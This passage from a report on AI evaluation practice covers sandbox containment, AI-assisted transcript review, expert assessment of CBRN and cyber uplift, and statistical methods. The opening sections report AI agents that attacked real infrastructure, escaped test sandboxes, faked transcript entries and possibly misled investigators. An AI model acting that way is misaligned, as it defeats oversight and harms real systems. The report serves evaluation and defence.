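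Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such an attack as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. An evaluator could easily dismiss the attack in the reruns, which were simulated, but the model had reasoned in the same way in July, when the people were real.

### Realism against containment

The Next Web's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) reported that security specialists disagree about whether evaluators should cut every test off from the internet. Some security firms argue that measuring what a model can do requires realistic conditions, including the internet access a real attacker has. The argument has some force, since a model may fail only because it can't download an ordinary tool. One compromise is to allow access only to the destinations a task needs.

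Isolating a test from the internet is also harder than it sounds. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access but got out through an internal service. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four further cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. An evaluator who checked only the written test plan would have missed this error, so someone has to try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before the test starts.

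*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends that organisations work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. It also recommends passwords and keys that expire quickly, advises operators to practise an emergency shutdown, and warns against relying only on prompts or a model's own safeguards. OpenAI did find after the incident that its production prompt and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But it had launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and at that scale even a rare behaviour may occur several times.

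### Reading transcripts with AI

After a test run, evaluators have to work out what happened. METR received about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, many of them several million tokens long. A million tokens of English would fill well over a thousand pages, so three people could not have read the transcripts in six days. The three had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in usage credits that OpenAI supplied free. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was also too much to check thoroughly.

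One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and METR did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Errors of judgment were harder to catch. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and in one case it described a plainly malicious and deceptive act without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. About 5% of the attacking agents had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled its investigators, though METR saw no specific instance of this.

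When a model counts how often a behavior occurs, the result also depends on how the behavior is defined. One automated search found that at least 20% of the agents had shown clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria gave a figure of around 50%. A person has to choose the definition, read examples that do and don't meet it, and report it along with the number.

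Investigators can check an automated analysis without reading all the material. To test how complete its collection was, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages. It also checked its reconstructed timing of events against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. To design such checks, an investigator must be able to guess where the automated analysis is likely to go wrong.

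Anthropic's search for its own incidents went wrong earlier, when the transcripts were being collected. In July it used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents. It missed a fourth because the search left out a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering files for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that contained them. The wider search found nothing else as serious. Even if a model reviews transcripts well, a person still has to confirm that it received all the relevant files.

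Even a complete transcript may be false in places. METR found that agents had faked some entries in about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one the agent ran. In the cases it found, the agents were testing the method in small and obvious ways. OpenAI, however, says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may have been looking at different records. The safest log is one the agent cannot change, and evaluators should know which of their logs meet that condition.

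AI systems also do other parts of the evaluator's work. Besides marking open-ended answers, they monitor other models' reasoning for signs of cheating while a test runs. OpenAI is building tools that use its models to look for weaknesses in its own test environments. Models can also draft new tasks, but ExploitGym shows why a person needs to confirm that each task has a working solution and that the grader can tell this solution from a shortcut. The model under test may also write its answer to persuade a model grader, even one that people have calibrated against human marks. OpenAI lists this among the known forms of cheating.

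The largest investigations are becoming impractical without AI. METR called a similar investigation without AI "completely infeasible" in the time it had, though it thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors its agents made. It expects that its published account still contains undetected errors.

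## Expert knowledge of biological, chemical and cyber threats

An engineer can build a test of 200 biology questions, run it on secure machines and confirm that a model answered most of them correctly. But only someone who knows why most attempts to make a weapon fail can judge whether those answers would have helped anyone make one. Judging whether a model would help someone attack a network also takes expert knowledge, though evaluators can test this more directly.

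### Breaking a threat into steps

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an uplift study on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons that Amazon carried out with a specialist firm, Nemesys Insights. The team split each kind of attack into a chain of steps. For chemical and biological weapons, the chain ran from acquiring resources through production and delivery to evading defences. The nuclear chain had no production step but included transport and a border crossing. An engineer who used one template for all four would have graded nuclear plans on steps that the scenario didn't require.

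Some steps in an attack matter far more than others. Suppose a novice attempting a hypothetical three-step attack has a 90% chance of completing each of the first two steps and a 2% chance of completing the third. The chance of completing all three is about 1.6%. A model that makes the first two steps certain raises this only to 2%, but one that increases the chance of completing the third step to 20% raises it to about 16%. A model could therefore do very well on a test of the easy steps and add almost nothing to the risk. Evaluators need to know where would-be attackers usually get stuck, which they learn from laboratory experience, past cases and sometimes intelligence that requires a security clearance.

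Experts also have to decide what kind of attacker to consider. Amazon's study required participants who planned chemical or biological attacks to have taken at least one college-level course in a relevant subject, but excluded anyone with a degree in it. This group is a reasonable stand-in for motivated amateurs, but it leaves out trained scientists. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that AI agents can now do some biological design work themselves and let experts try far more designs than before. Threat models that treat AI only as a source of advice may need to be revised, because agents change who can carry out each step.

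Some of Amazon's participants planned an attack with a search engine alone, and others had the model from the start. A third group wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model's help the next day. Two panels graded the plans without knowing which group wrote them. Technical experts scored each step for accuracy and completeness. Operational experts estimated, among other things, whether security forces would stop the attacker, which a good chemist may not know how to judge.

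Some model-assisted plans were rated equal to expert instruction, but Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material gain over public tools only for radiological weapons. An evaluator who judged only the quality of the instructions would have reported a danger in more domains than the comparison with public tools supported. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the comparison rests on experts' opinions of what would have happened.

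### The Virology Capabilities Test

Experts spend much of their effort writing questions that serve as proxies for a dangerous step without teaching it. The best-known example in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published in 2025. Virologists wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, of which 172 require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting and leave out explicitly hazardous material. They measure practical knowledge relevant to the risk of an attack, not the ability to carry one out.

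Researchers compare people and models using questions that each offer 4 to 10 statements, and the respondent must select every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten, so a low score can still reflect real knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gives the expert virologists' average score as 22.2%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. OpenAI's o3, a leading model in early 2025, outperformed 94% of the virologists, even within their own specialities. But virologists normally ask colleagues about problems at work, so this comparison does not show that o3 could outperform a whole laboratory.

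Zhang and colleagues also gave the questions to novices, who scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7%, above the experts' average, when they also had several AI models. These VCT scores come from only ten people, who alternated between working with and without AI. Across all eight sets of tasks in the study, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%.

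AI made no clear difference on one long virology exercise, where novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed much of the work AI would have helped with. Task designers can easily remove an important step in this way without meaning to.

### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI also helps novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work either with the internet alone or with the internet and the leading AI models, which lacked the usual safety filters. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The tasks used a harmless virus to model how a virus is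 produced from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. With so few successes, the trial had little power to detect a moderate effect.

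People with AI did tend to get further. They had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others (*P* = 0.059). In an unplanned analysis, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62).

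Several things could explain why these results look so different from the question scores. Experts write VCT's questions in expert terms, whereas a novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the reply makes sense. About 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show the tacit skill that text leaves out. A VCT question also covers one problem, while the trial required a long series of correct decisions and careful handling.

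The models also gave a lot of wrong advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then assemble them by hand. In the original analysis, 56 participants with AI access had requested the right pieces but only 12 had finished, which suggested that manual skill was the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones.

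Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and a method that could work, so the success rate for the manual step could be as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56). People who chose well may also have been better at the manual work, so 41% is probably too high for novices in general. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, and they think a new trial could find more uplift. A general data analyst would probably have missed the problem, because finding it required reading a laboratory notebook and recognising that the recorded plan couldn't have worked.

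Experts had not predicted the trial's results well. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) what share of each trial group would finish the core tasks. The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the virologists and the superforecasters.

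| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Seventeen virologists is a small sample, and chance may explain part of the difference. Still, people who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it is for a beginner, and they can be wrong about which step is hard. Hong and colleagues expected growing cells to be difficult, since scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Threat models depend on expert judgements of difficulty, so these are worth testing against what novices do.

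### Practice networks and real vulnerabilities

Cyber evaluators can let a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network instead of a real one. Specialists build this network, called a cyber range, with computers, services and weaknesses. In the UK AISI's earlier ranges, they arranged the weaknesses into a chain that the attacker had to work through. The Decoder describes one of these ranges, "The Last Ones", as a 32-step attack on a corporate network with about 20 machines. Evaluators can use the chain to see how far a model got before it failed. To design a chain, a specialist has to know which weaknesses real companies have and how an intruder moves from one machine to the next.

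Other tests isolate one part of an attack. In ExploitBench, the model is given a vulnerability to turn into a working attack, so the test doesn't show whether the model could have found the vulnerability. UK AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, used ExploitBench and The Last Ones to assess the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent leading models on both tests.

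The institute's own ranges soon stopped being difficult. UK AISI published the first three results below in May 2026 and the other three on 1 December.

| Range | Model | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
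| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is the hardest of the three. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and that its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. Experts spent five months building it, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, and the institute expected it to remain unsolved for some time. The fastest successful run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. The people who built the range overestimated how hard their own field would be for someone else, which is the opposite of the virologists' mistake.

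A specialist still has to say what the result means for a real company. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Someone has to read the transcripts to work out whether the model would have found another way in without the error.

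The lack of defenders is harder to allow for. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of practice networks from June, found that the agents of the time often missed hidden ways in and set off honeypots, decoys that defenders plant to catch intruders. Newer models are clearly better at getting in, but evaluators can't tell from a network that nobody is watching whether the models would go unnoticed. Even so, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the institute consulted on its ranges, advised that organisations must reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

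### When the model outperforms the grader

An expert who answers 22% of VCT's questions correctly would be a poor judge of a model that answers more. The test works because each question's author and reviewers together know that question better than the average virologist does. But as models improve, a disagreement between the model and the answer key is more likely to mean that the key is wrong. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, written as he stepped down as director of SecureBio's AI group, Donoughe warns that once models surpass the best scientists, those scientists can no longer supply the correct answers. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison et al., 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are already too easy to tell evaluators much, though the harder ones still separate newer models from older ones.

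Donoughe reports that scientists also tend to overestimate how much they agree, even on topics that seem uncontroversial. They disagree very widely about what a capability means for risk. Parry and colleagues asked their 77 forecasters and experts how likely people were to cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed considerably after respondents saw the trial results and one another's forecasts.

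Specialists also disagree about how much an attacker's inexperience protects against misuse. Jia, Bostock, Mak and SecureBio colleagues (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. Others took the 2025 trial as confirmation that hands-on skill is a serious obstacle. If an evaluator asks only one expert what a score implies, the answer will therefore depend heavily on which expert they chose.

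The usual remedy is a panel, which reduces the influence of one person's views, especially if members grade separately and don't know which answers came from a model. A panel doesn't correct an error that the whole profession shares, and the virologists' forecasts suggest that such errors exist.

Experts can often check an answer they couldn't have produced. For the *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026), reviewers examined 91 answers to sequence questions by hand, because many questions had several valid solutions and the answer key listed only one. They accepted at least 59 as biologically valid and rejected others for specific faults, such as a DNA design that left out part of the requested sequence. The reviewers were assessing their own team's system, so an outside panel would have been more convincing.

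Software can do some of this checking. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) runs models' plans for assembling DNA through a simulator, which reports the first error that would block the plan. The simulator can't show whether later steps would have worked or capture every difference in materials and handling. The benchmark's written answers still need to be judged, which is done by another language model. Checking is easier for cyber evaluators because they can run an attack and see whether it works, though they also need to check for the kind of cheating that ExploitGym's grader missed.

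A physical experiment provides stronger evidence. SecureBio had a laboratory robot follow a protocol written by a model, and sequencing confirmed that the DNA had assembled correctly. Evaluators can also ask a model to predict the result of an unpublished experiment. OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 this way on 21 results from seven academics, according to the system card quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). The score doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, and the model can't have read the answers, but 21 results are too few for a precise estimate.

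Experts still have to choose which experiments are worth predicting and make sure the material is realistic. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw laboratory data, because images selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of ordinary work. Donoughe adds that experiments don't help in judging a new theory or research direction, whose value may only become clear much later. People who know the threat will also still have to judge whether a result would matter to an attacker, because an experiment can't show that.

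### Hiring specialists or relying on them

An organisation that tests models for many kinds of risk can't employ a leading expert in each. It can keep engineers and statisticians on staff and bring in specialists when it needs them, as Amazon did with Nemesys Insights. The same team can use its elicitation skills in every domain, apply one standard of evidence, and find different experts when the threat changes. Amazon's study covered four kinds of weapon, which few specialist firms could have done alone.

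The weakness of this arrangement is that generalists write the brief. A virologist who is brought in only to grade answers may never notice that the test covers the wrong step. Amazon avoided this by involving its specialists in the design, and several of them are co-authors of the paper.

SecureBio, an example of the specialist approach, writes its own tests, maintains a network of subject experts, and says it works with all the frontier AI companies and all the major government AI agencies. It does not openly license one of its newer tests, so that it can use the test for independent assessment. Another specialist, Signature Science (2026), designs laboratory tests of uplift for biological and chemical threats.

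Permanent specialist teams seem most useful for laboratory trials. *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* (GovAI; also published by METR, 2026), which draws on the 2025 trial, identifies talent, especially in running operations, as the main barrier to more trials, ahead of cost. It recommends running trials every six months, independently of developers' release schedules, to check the question-based tests. A generalist team that hired a new group of biologists for each model would struggle to keep to that schedule.

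Relying on a few specialists carries risks. If most developers use tests from the same organisation, a mistake in those tests will affect all their reports. SecureBio's staff have also taken a public position on how much a lack of laboratory experience protects against misuse, and other qualified people disagree. A developer that relies on SecureBio to interpret a biology score should therefore get a second opinion from specialists who hold a different view.

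## Statistical skill

A test has a limited number of questions and runs, so an evaluator who repeated it with other, equally good questions would get a somewhat different score. Statistical methods estimate how much the score would vary. Most of the formulas are short, and serious mistakes usually come from applying them to data they don't fit.

### The error in a single score

The standard error is roughly how far a score would typically move if the evaluator repeated the test with fresh questions. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent questions, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from about 50% to 70%. Over many tests, about 95% of such intervals should contain the true rate. Halving the standard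 error takes four times as many questions.

Suppose a developer has promised stronger precautions if its model can pass 25% of a set of tasks, and the model passes 20 out of 100. The standard error is 4 percentage points and the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is about 27% (20 + 1.645 × 4), so the evaluator can't rule out that the model has crossed the threshold.

Asking each question several times reduces the standard error only up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates error due to the choice of questions from error due to variation in the model's answers between runs. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. With 100 such questions asked once each, the standard error is 5 percentage points. Asking each question ten times reduces it to 3.2 points, and no number of repeats brings it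 below 2.9. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as answers to 1,000 independent questions would wrongly report a standard error of 1.6 points.

The right figure also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the US standards agency published in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on these particular questions, from "generalized accuracy", the score across all questions of the same kind. In Miller's example with ten repeats, the standard error is 1.3 points for benchmark accuracy and 3.2 for generalized accuracy. The difference between two models can therefore be statistically significant for benchmark accuracy but not for generalized accuracy. Claims about danger nearly always concern generalized accuracy, because the problems an attacker faces won't be the ones in the test.

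### Questions that come in groups

The formula assumes independent questions, but test writers often produce several from one source, such as a scientific paper or a piece of software. A model that gets one of these questions right tends to get the others right too. If questions come in groups of *m*, with a correlation of *ρ* within each group, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*). If the 100 questions above form 20 groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is √3. The standard error rises from 4.9 to about 8.5 points, and the interval widens to about 43% to 77%. The test is then about as informative as one with 33 independent questions.

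Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on a school mathematics test with many variants of each problem template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems, varying the number of templates they came from, and checked how often the ordinary 95% interval contained the score for the whole pool.

| How the 100 problems were drawn | Typical variation in score (points) | Intervals containing the true score |
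|---|---|---|
| 100 templates, 1 variant each | 2.7 | 99% |
| 50 templates, 2 variants each | 3.9 | 92% |
| 20 templates, 5 variants each | 6.6 | 69% |
| 10 templates, 10 variants each | 9.2 | 51% |

The ordinary intervals were about equally wide in all four rows, so nothing in the printed result would have warned a reader.

The size of the effect varies a lot. Miller found that allowing for groups tripled the standard error on one reading test but raised it by only 10% on another. With many groups, an evaluator can estimate the correction from the test's own results, but this fails with only a few. Qiu drew 40 tasks from two code repositories in a software test and estimated the error by resampling whole repositories. The resulting "95%" intervals contained the true score 53% of the time, and never when all the tasks came from a single repository. Estimating the correlation from the public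 results of ten earlier systems brought coverage back to 94–95%.

### When the model never succeeds

In many tests for dangerous abilities, the model fails every task. *p* is then 0 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator were certain of the model's true success rate.

A better method is to calculate the highest true success rate that would still be plausible after a run of failures. A model with success rate *p* fails *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this probability to 5% gives an upper limit on *p* of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), at 95% confidence. Zero successes in 20 attempts therefore still allows a true rate of up to 13.9%. An attacker using a model with that success rate would have a 78% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. To bring the limit below 1%, the evaluator would need 299 failures in a row.

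By the same reasoning, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on the UK institute's Zero Energy network imply a true success rate of at least 78% under those conditions.

An upper bound on a model's success rate applies only to the kind of attempt the evaluator sampled. If a model fails one task 20 times, the evaluator can estimate an upper bound for that task but learns little about others. If a broken tool caused all 20 failures, they provide no upper bound on the model's ability.

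### Comparing two models

Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 50. If the evaluator knows only the totals, the standard error of the 10-point difference is √(0.24/100 + 0.25/100), or 7 points. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the models might be equally good.

If both models answered the same questions, the evaluator can estimate the difference more precisely from the same data by comparing them question by question. Suppose both were right on 45 questions, only A on 15, only B on 5, and neither on 35. Only the 20 questions on which the models disagree contribute to the difference. The variance of the difference per question is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19, and the standard error falls to √(0.19/100), or 4.4 points. The interval is now about 1.5 to 18.5 points, which excludes zero.

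Paired analysis, which compares models question by question, works because models tend to do badly on the same questions. It requires the score on each question, which developers often leave out of their reports, so an outside evaluator may have to ask for it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Wang (2025) showing that paired analysis can be several times more powerful than unpaired analysis.

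When a test consists of a few runs at one long task, there are no matching questions to pair. For example, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 runs on The Last Ones, and the newer Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10. By a standard exact test, two equally capable models would produce a gap at least that large about 37% of the time, so those results alone are weak evidence that one model was better.

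### Statistical power and small uplift studies

Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80% power and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. A paired comparison then needs about 7.85 × *v*/*d*² questions, where *d* is the difference to detect and *v* is the variance of the per-question difference. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the 80% power. In the example above, detecting a 10-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.19/0.01, or about 149 questions. With 100 questions, the power is about 63%.

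For a finer comparison, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap with *v* at 1/9 takes 969 questions. Few tests written by specialists are that long. When the number of questions is fixed, an evaluator can use the same formula to calculate the smallest difference the test could reliably detect. If that is larger than the difference that matters, the test may not be worth running in its current form. Repeating the questions can help. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, asking each ten times instead of once cuts the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to 7.5.

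Uplift studies need many participants because each usually supplies one success or failure. Suppose 10% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, and the evaluator wants to know whether a model doubles that to 20%. Each group needs 7.85 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8)/0.1², or about 196 people. With 40 people per group, the study would detect a doubling only about a quarter of the time.

If four people succeed in each group of 40, the observed difference is zero, but its 95% interval extends about 13 percentage points either way. Even this interval is approximate because there are so few successes. Evaluators could therefore report that they "found no uplift" when the model had more than doubled the success rate, from 10% to 23%. The 2025 laboratory trial had the same problem.

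To argue that a model makes no meaningful difference, evaluators should decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the whole interval for the difference lies below that threshold. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AISI, rightly treats a non-significant result as inconclusive. Its test for equivalence is less convincing, because it treats two models as equivalent if the interval for one lies entirely within the interval for the other. If one model solves 60 of 100 tasks and another solves 3 of 5, the second model's interval, from about 22% to 88%, contains the first's, but only because the evaluator has tested the second model on so few tasks.

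Running many tests makes false positives more likely. If a model is no better than its predecessor on any of 20 independent tests, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will show a significant difference at the 5% level. The usual corrections require stronger evidence from each test, which makes real dangers easier to miss. Before seeing the results, an evaluator has to decide whether a false positive or a missed danger would be worse.

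### Disputes over method

Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommended standard errors based on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, whatever the individual observations look like. The 1.96 in a confidence interval comes from that distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) replied in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the approximation fails for the small, specialised tests that evaluators increasingly use. If a model solves 19 of 20 tasks, the normal interval runs from 85% to an impossible 105%. The Wilson interval, an alternative from 1927, runs from 76% to 99%.

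In simulations with 100 independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. Bayesian intervals combine the data with a prior, a statement of which success rates seemed plausible beforehand. They agree with Miller that the normal approximation works when there are thousands of questions.

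That 2.5-point shortfall is small compared with the effect of ignoring groups, which cut coverage to 69% or 51% in Qiu's experiment. On a 100-question test with a middling score, an evaluator who spots the groups but uses the simpler interval will usually do better than one who uses a more accurate interval but misses the groups. The interval formula matters more when a test has only 10 or 20 tasks, or when the model passes or fails nearly all of them.

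A hierarchical model estimates several levels of the data together, such as answers within questions and questions within subjects. Results from one subject then inform the estimates for the others, which helps when some have fewer than 20 observations. Luettgau and colleagues argue that Miller's approach needs more data than costly agent tests can supply. In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. The simple average over all answers is about 78%, mostly because there were more reasoning questions, whereas the hierarchical estimate is midway between the two subjects' scores. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses similar models to estimate, from few trials, how much performance depends on the wording of the prompt template.

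Sharing information across related tasks in a hierarchical model could be risky in a safety test. If an AI model does poorly on nine tasks and unexpectedly well on a tenth, the hierarchical model may pull the tenth estimate down towards the others, even though the exception may be what the evaluator is looking for.

The choice of prior can matter even more. With no successes in 20 attempts and a prior under which every success rate is equally likely, the Bayesian upper limit is about 13%. If the evaluator also counts 98 failures by an earlier model as though the new model had produced them, the limit drops to 2.5%. That would be a poor assumption if the new model is more capable. Luettgau and colleagues reply that a prior at least makes the assumption explicit, so others can criticise it.

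NIST tried a related method, generalized linear mixed models, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method often gave narrower intervals than simple averaging but relied on more assumptions, only some of which the evaluator can check. It also showed where the variation came from. On two sets of reasoning tasks with the same average score of about 83%, models answered individual questions more consistently in one set than in the other. NIST concludes that no single formula suits every evaluation and leaves the choice to the evaluator.

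The newer methods also have limits. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, found that the Bayesian method Bowyer and colleagues propose for paired comparisons deteriorates beyond about 125 questions. Arawjo also warns against using bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly resampling the data, for tests with fewer than 100 questions. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would report none for the institute's sets of 10 to 12 network runs.

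### Scores marked by a language model

When a language model judges the answers, its mistakes add another source of error. Researchers often show that the judge agrees well with people and then analyse its scores as if people had given them. Arawjo found that this produces too many false positives and that, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk is highest when agreement looks almost perfect. A judge that agrees well with people overall can still be biased towards one model. If it slightly favours long answers and one model writes longer ones, the bias will look like a difference in ability.

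One remedy, prediction-powered inference, uses a sample of human marks to correct the judge. Suppose a judge passes 70% of 1,000 answers. On another 100 answers, chosen at random, the judge passes 70 and experts pass 62. Subtracting the 8-point difference gives a corrected score of 62%. If the judge was too generous on ten of those 100 answers and too strict on two, the standard error is about 3.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the judge's marks alone. Most of that uncertainty comes from the small number of human marks, so having the judge mark more answers would barely reduce it.

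The choice of judge and the wording of its instructions also affect the result. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that ignoring such choices made standard errors 53–70% too small in two applications.

### Construct validity

A precise score is of little use if the test lacks construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is named for. Confidence intervals don't account for this problem, so researchers look for other evidence. They can ask experts whether the tasks cover the important parts of the ability, and run experiments to check whether scores predict what people do in practice. They can also compare scores across tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two long-standing criteria. Tests of the same ability should give related results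 (convergent validity), and those results should be distinguishable from results on tests of other abilities (discriminant validity). If a virology test ranks models exactly as a general mathematics test does, it may be measuring overall capability and providing little information about virology.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

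Some failures of validity are hard to see from the questions alone. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics competition that bans calculators, so its problem setters choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. NAAIMES describes a more general pressure on evaluators, who may end up measuring whatever a machine can mark most easily because they want automatic marking.

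A more recent review, *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026), suggests that missing uncertainty estimates are still common in at least one field. It found that 21 of 28 reported results (75%) in evaluations of AI hiring systems had no measure of variability. Both reviews cover research literature, so frontier evaluators may do better or worse.

Guidance on evaluations now sets higher statistical standards. For chemical and biological evaluations, the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) requires a measure of uncertainty at minimum and the number of runs for full credit. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting results. NAAIMES built on that draft in July and recommends power analysis to decide how many questions a test needs.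 For uplift studies, it refers evaluators to RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025).

### What a written exam could test

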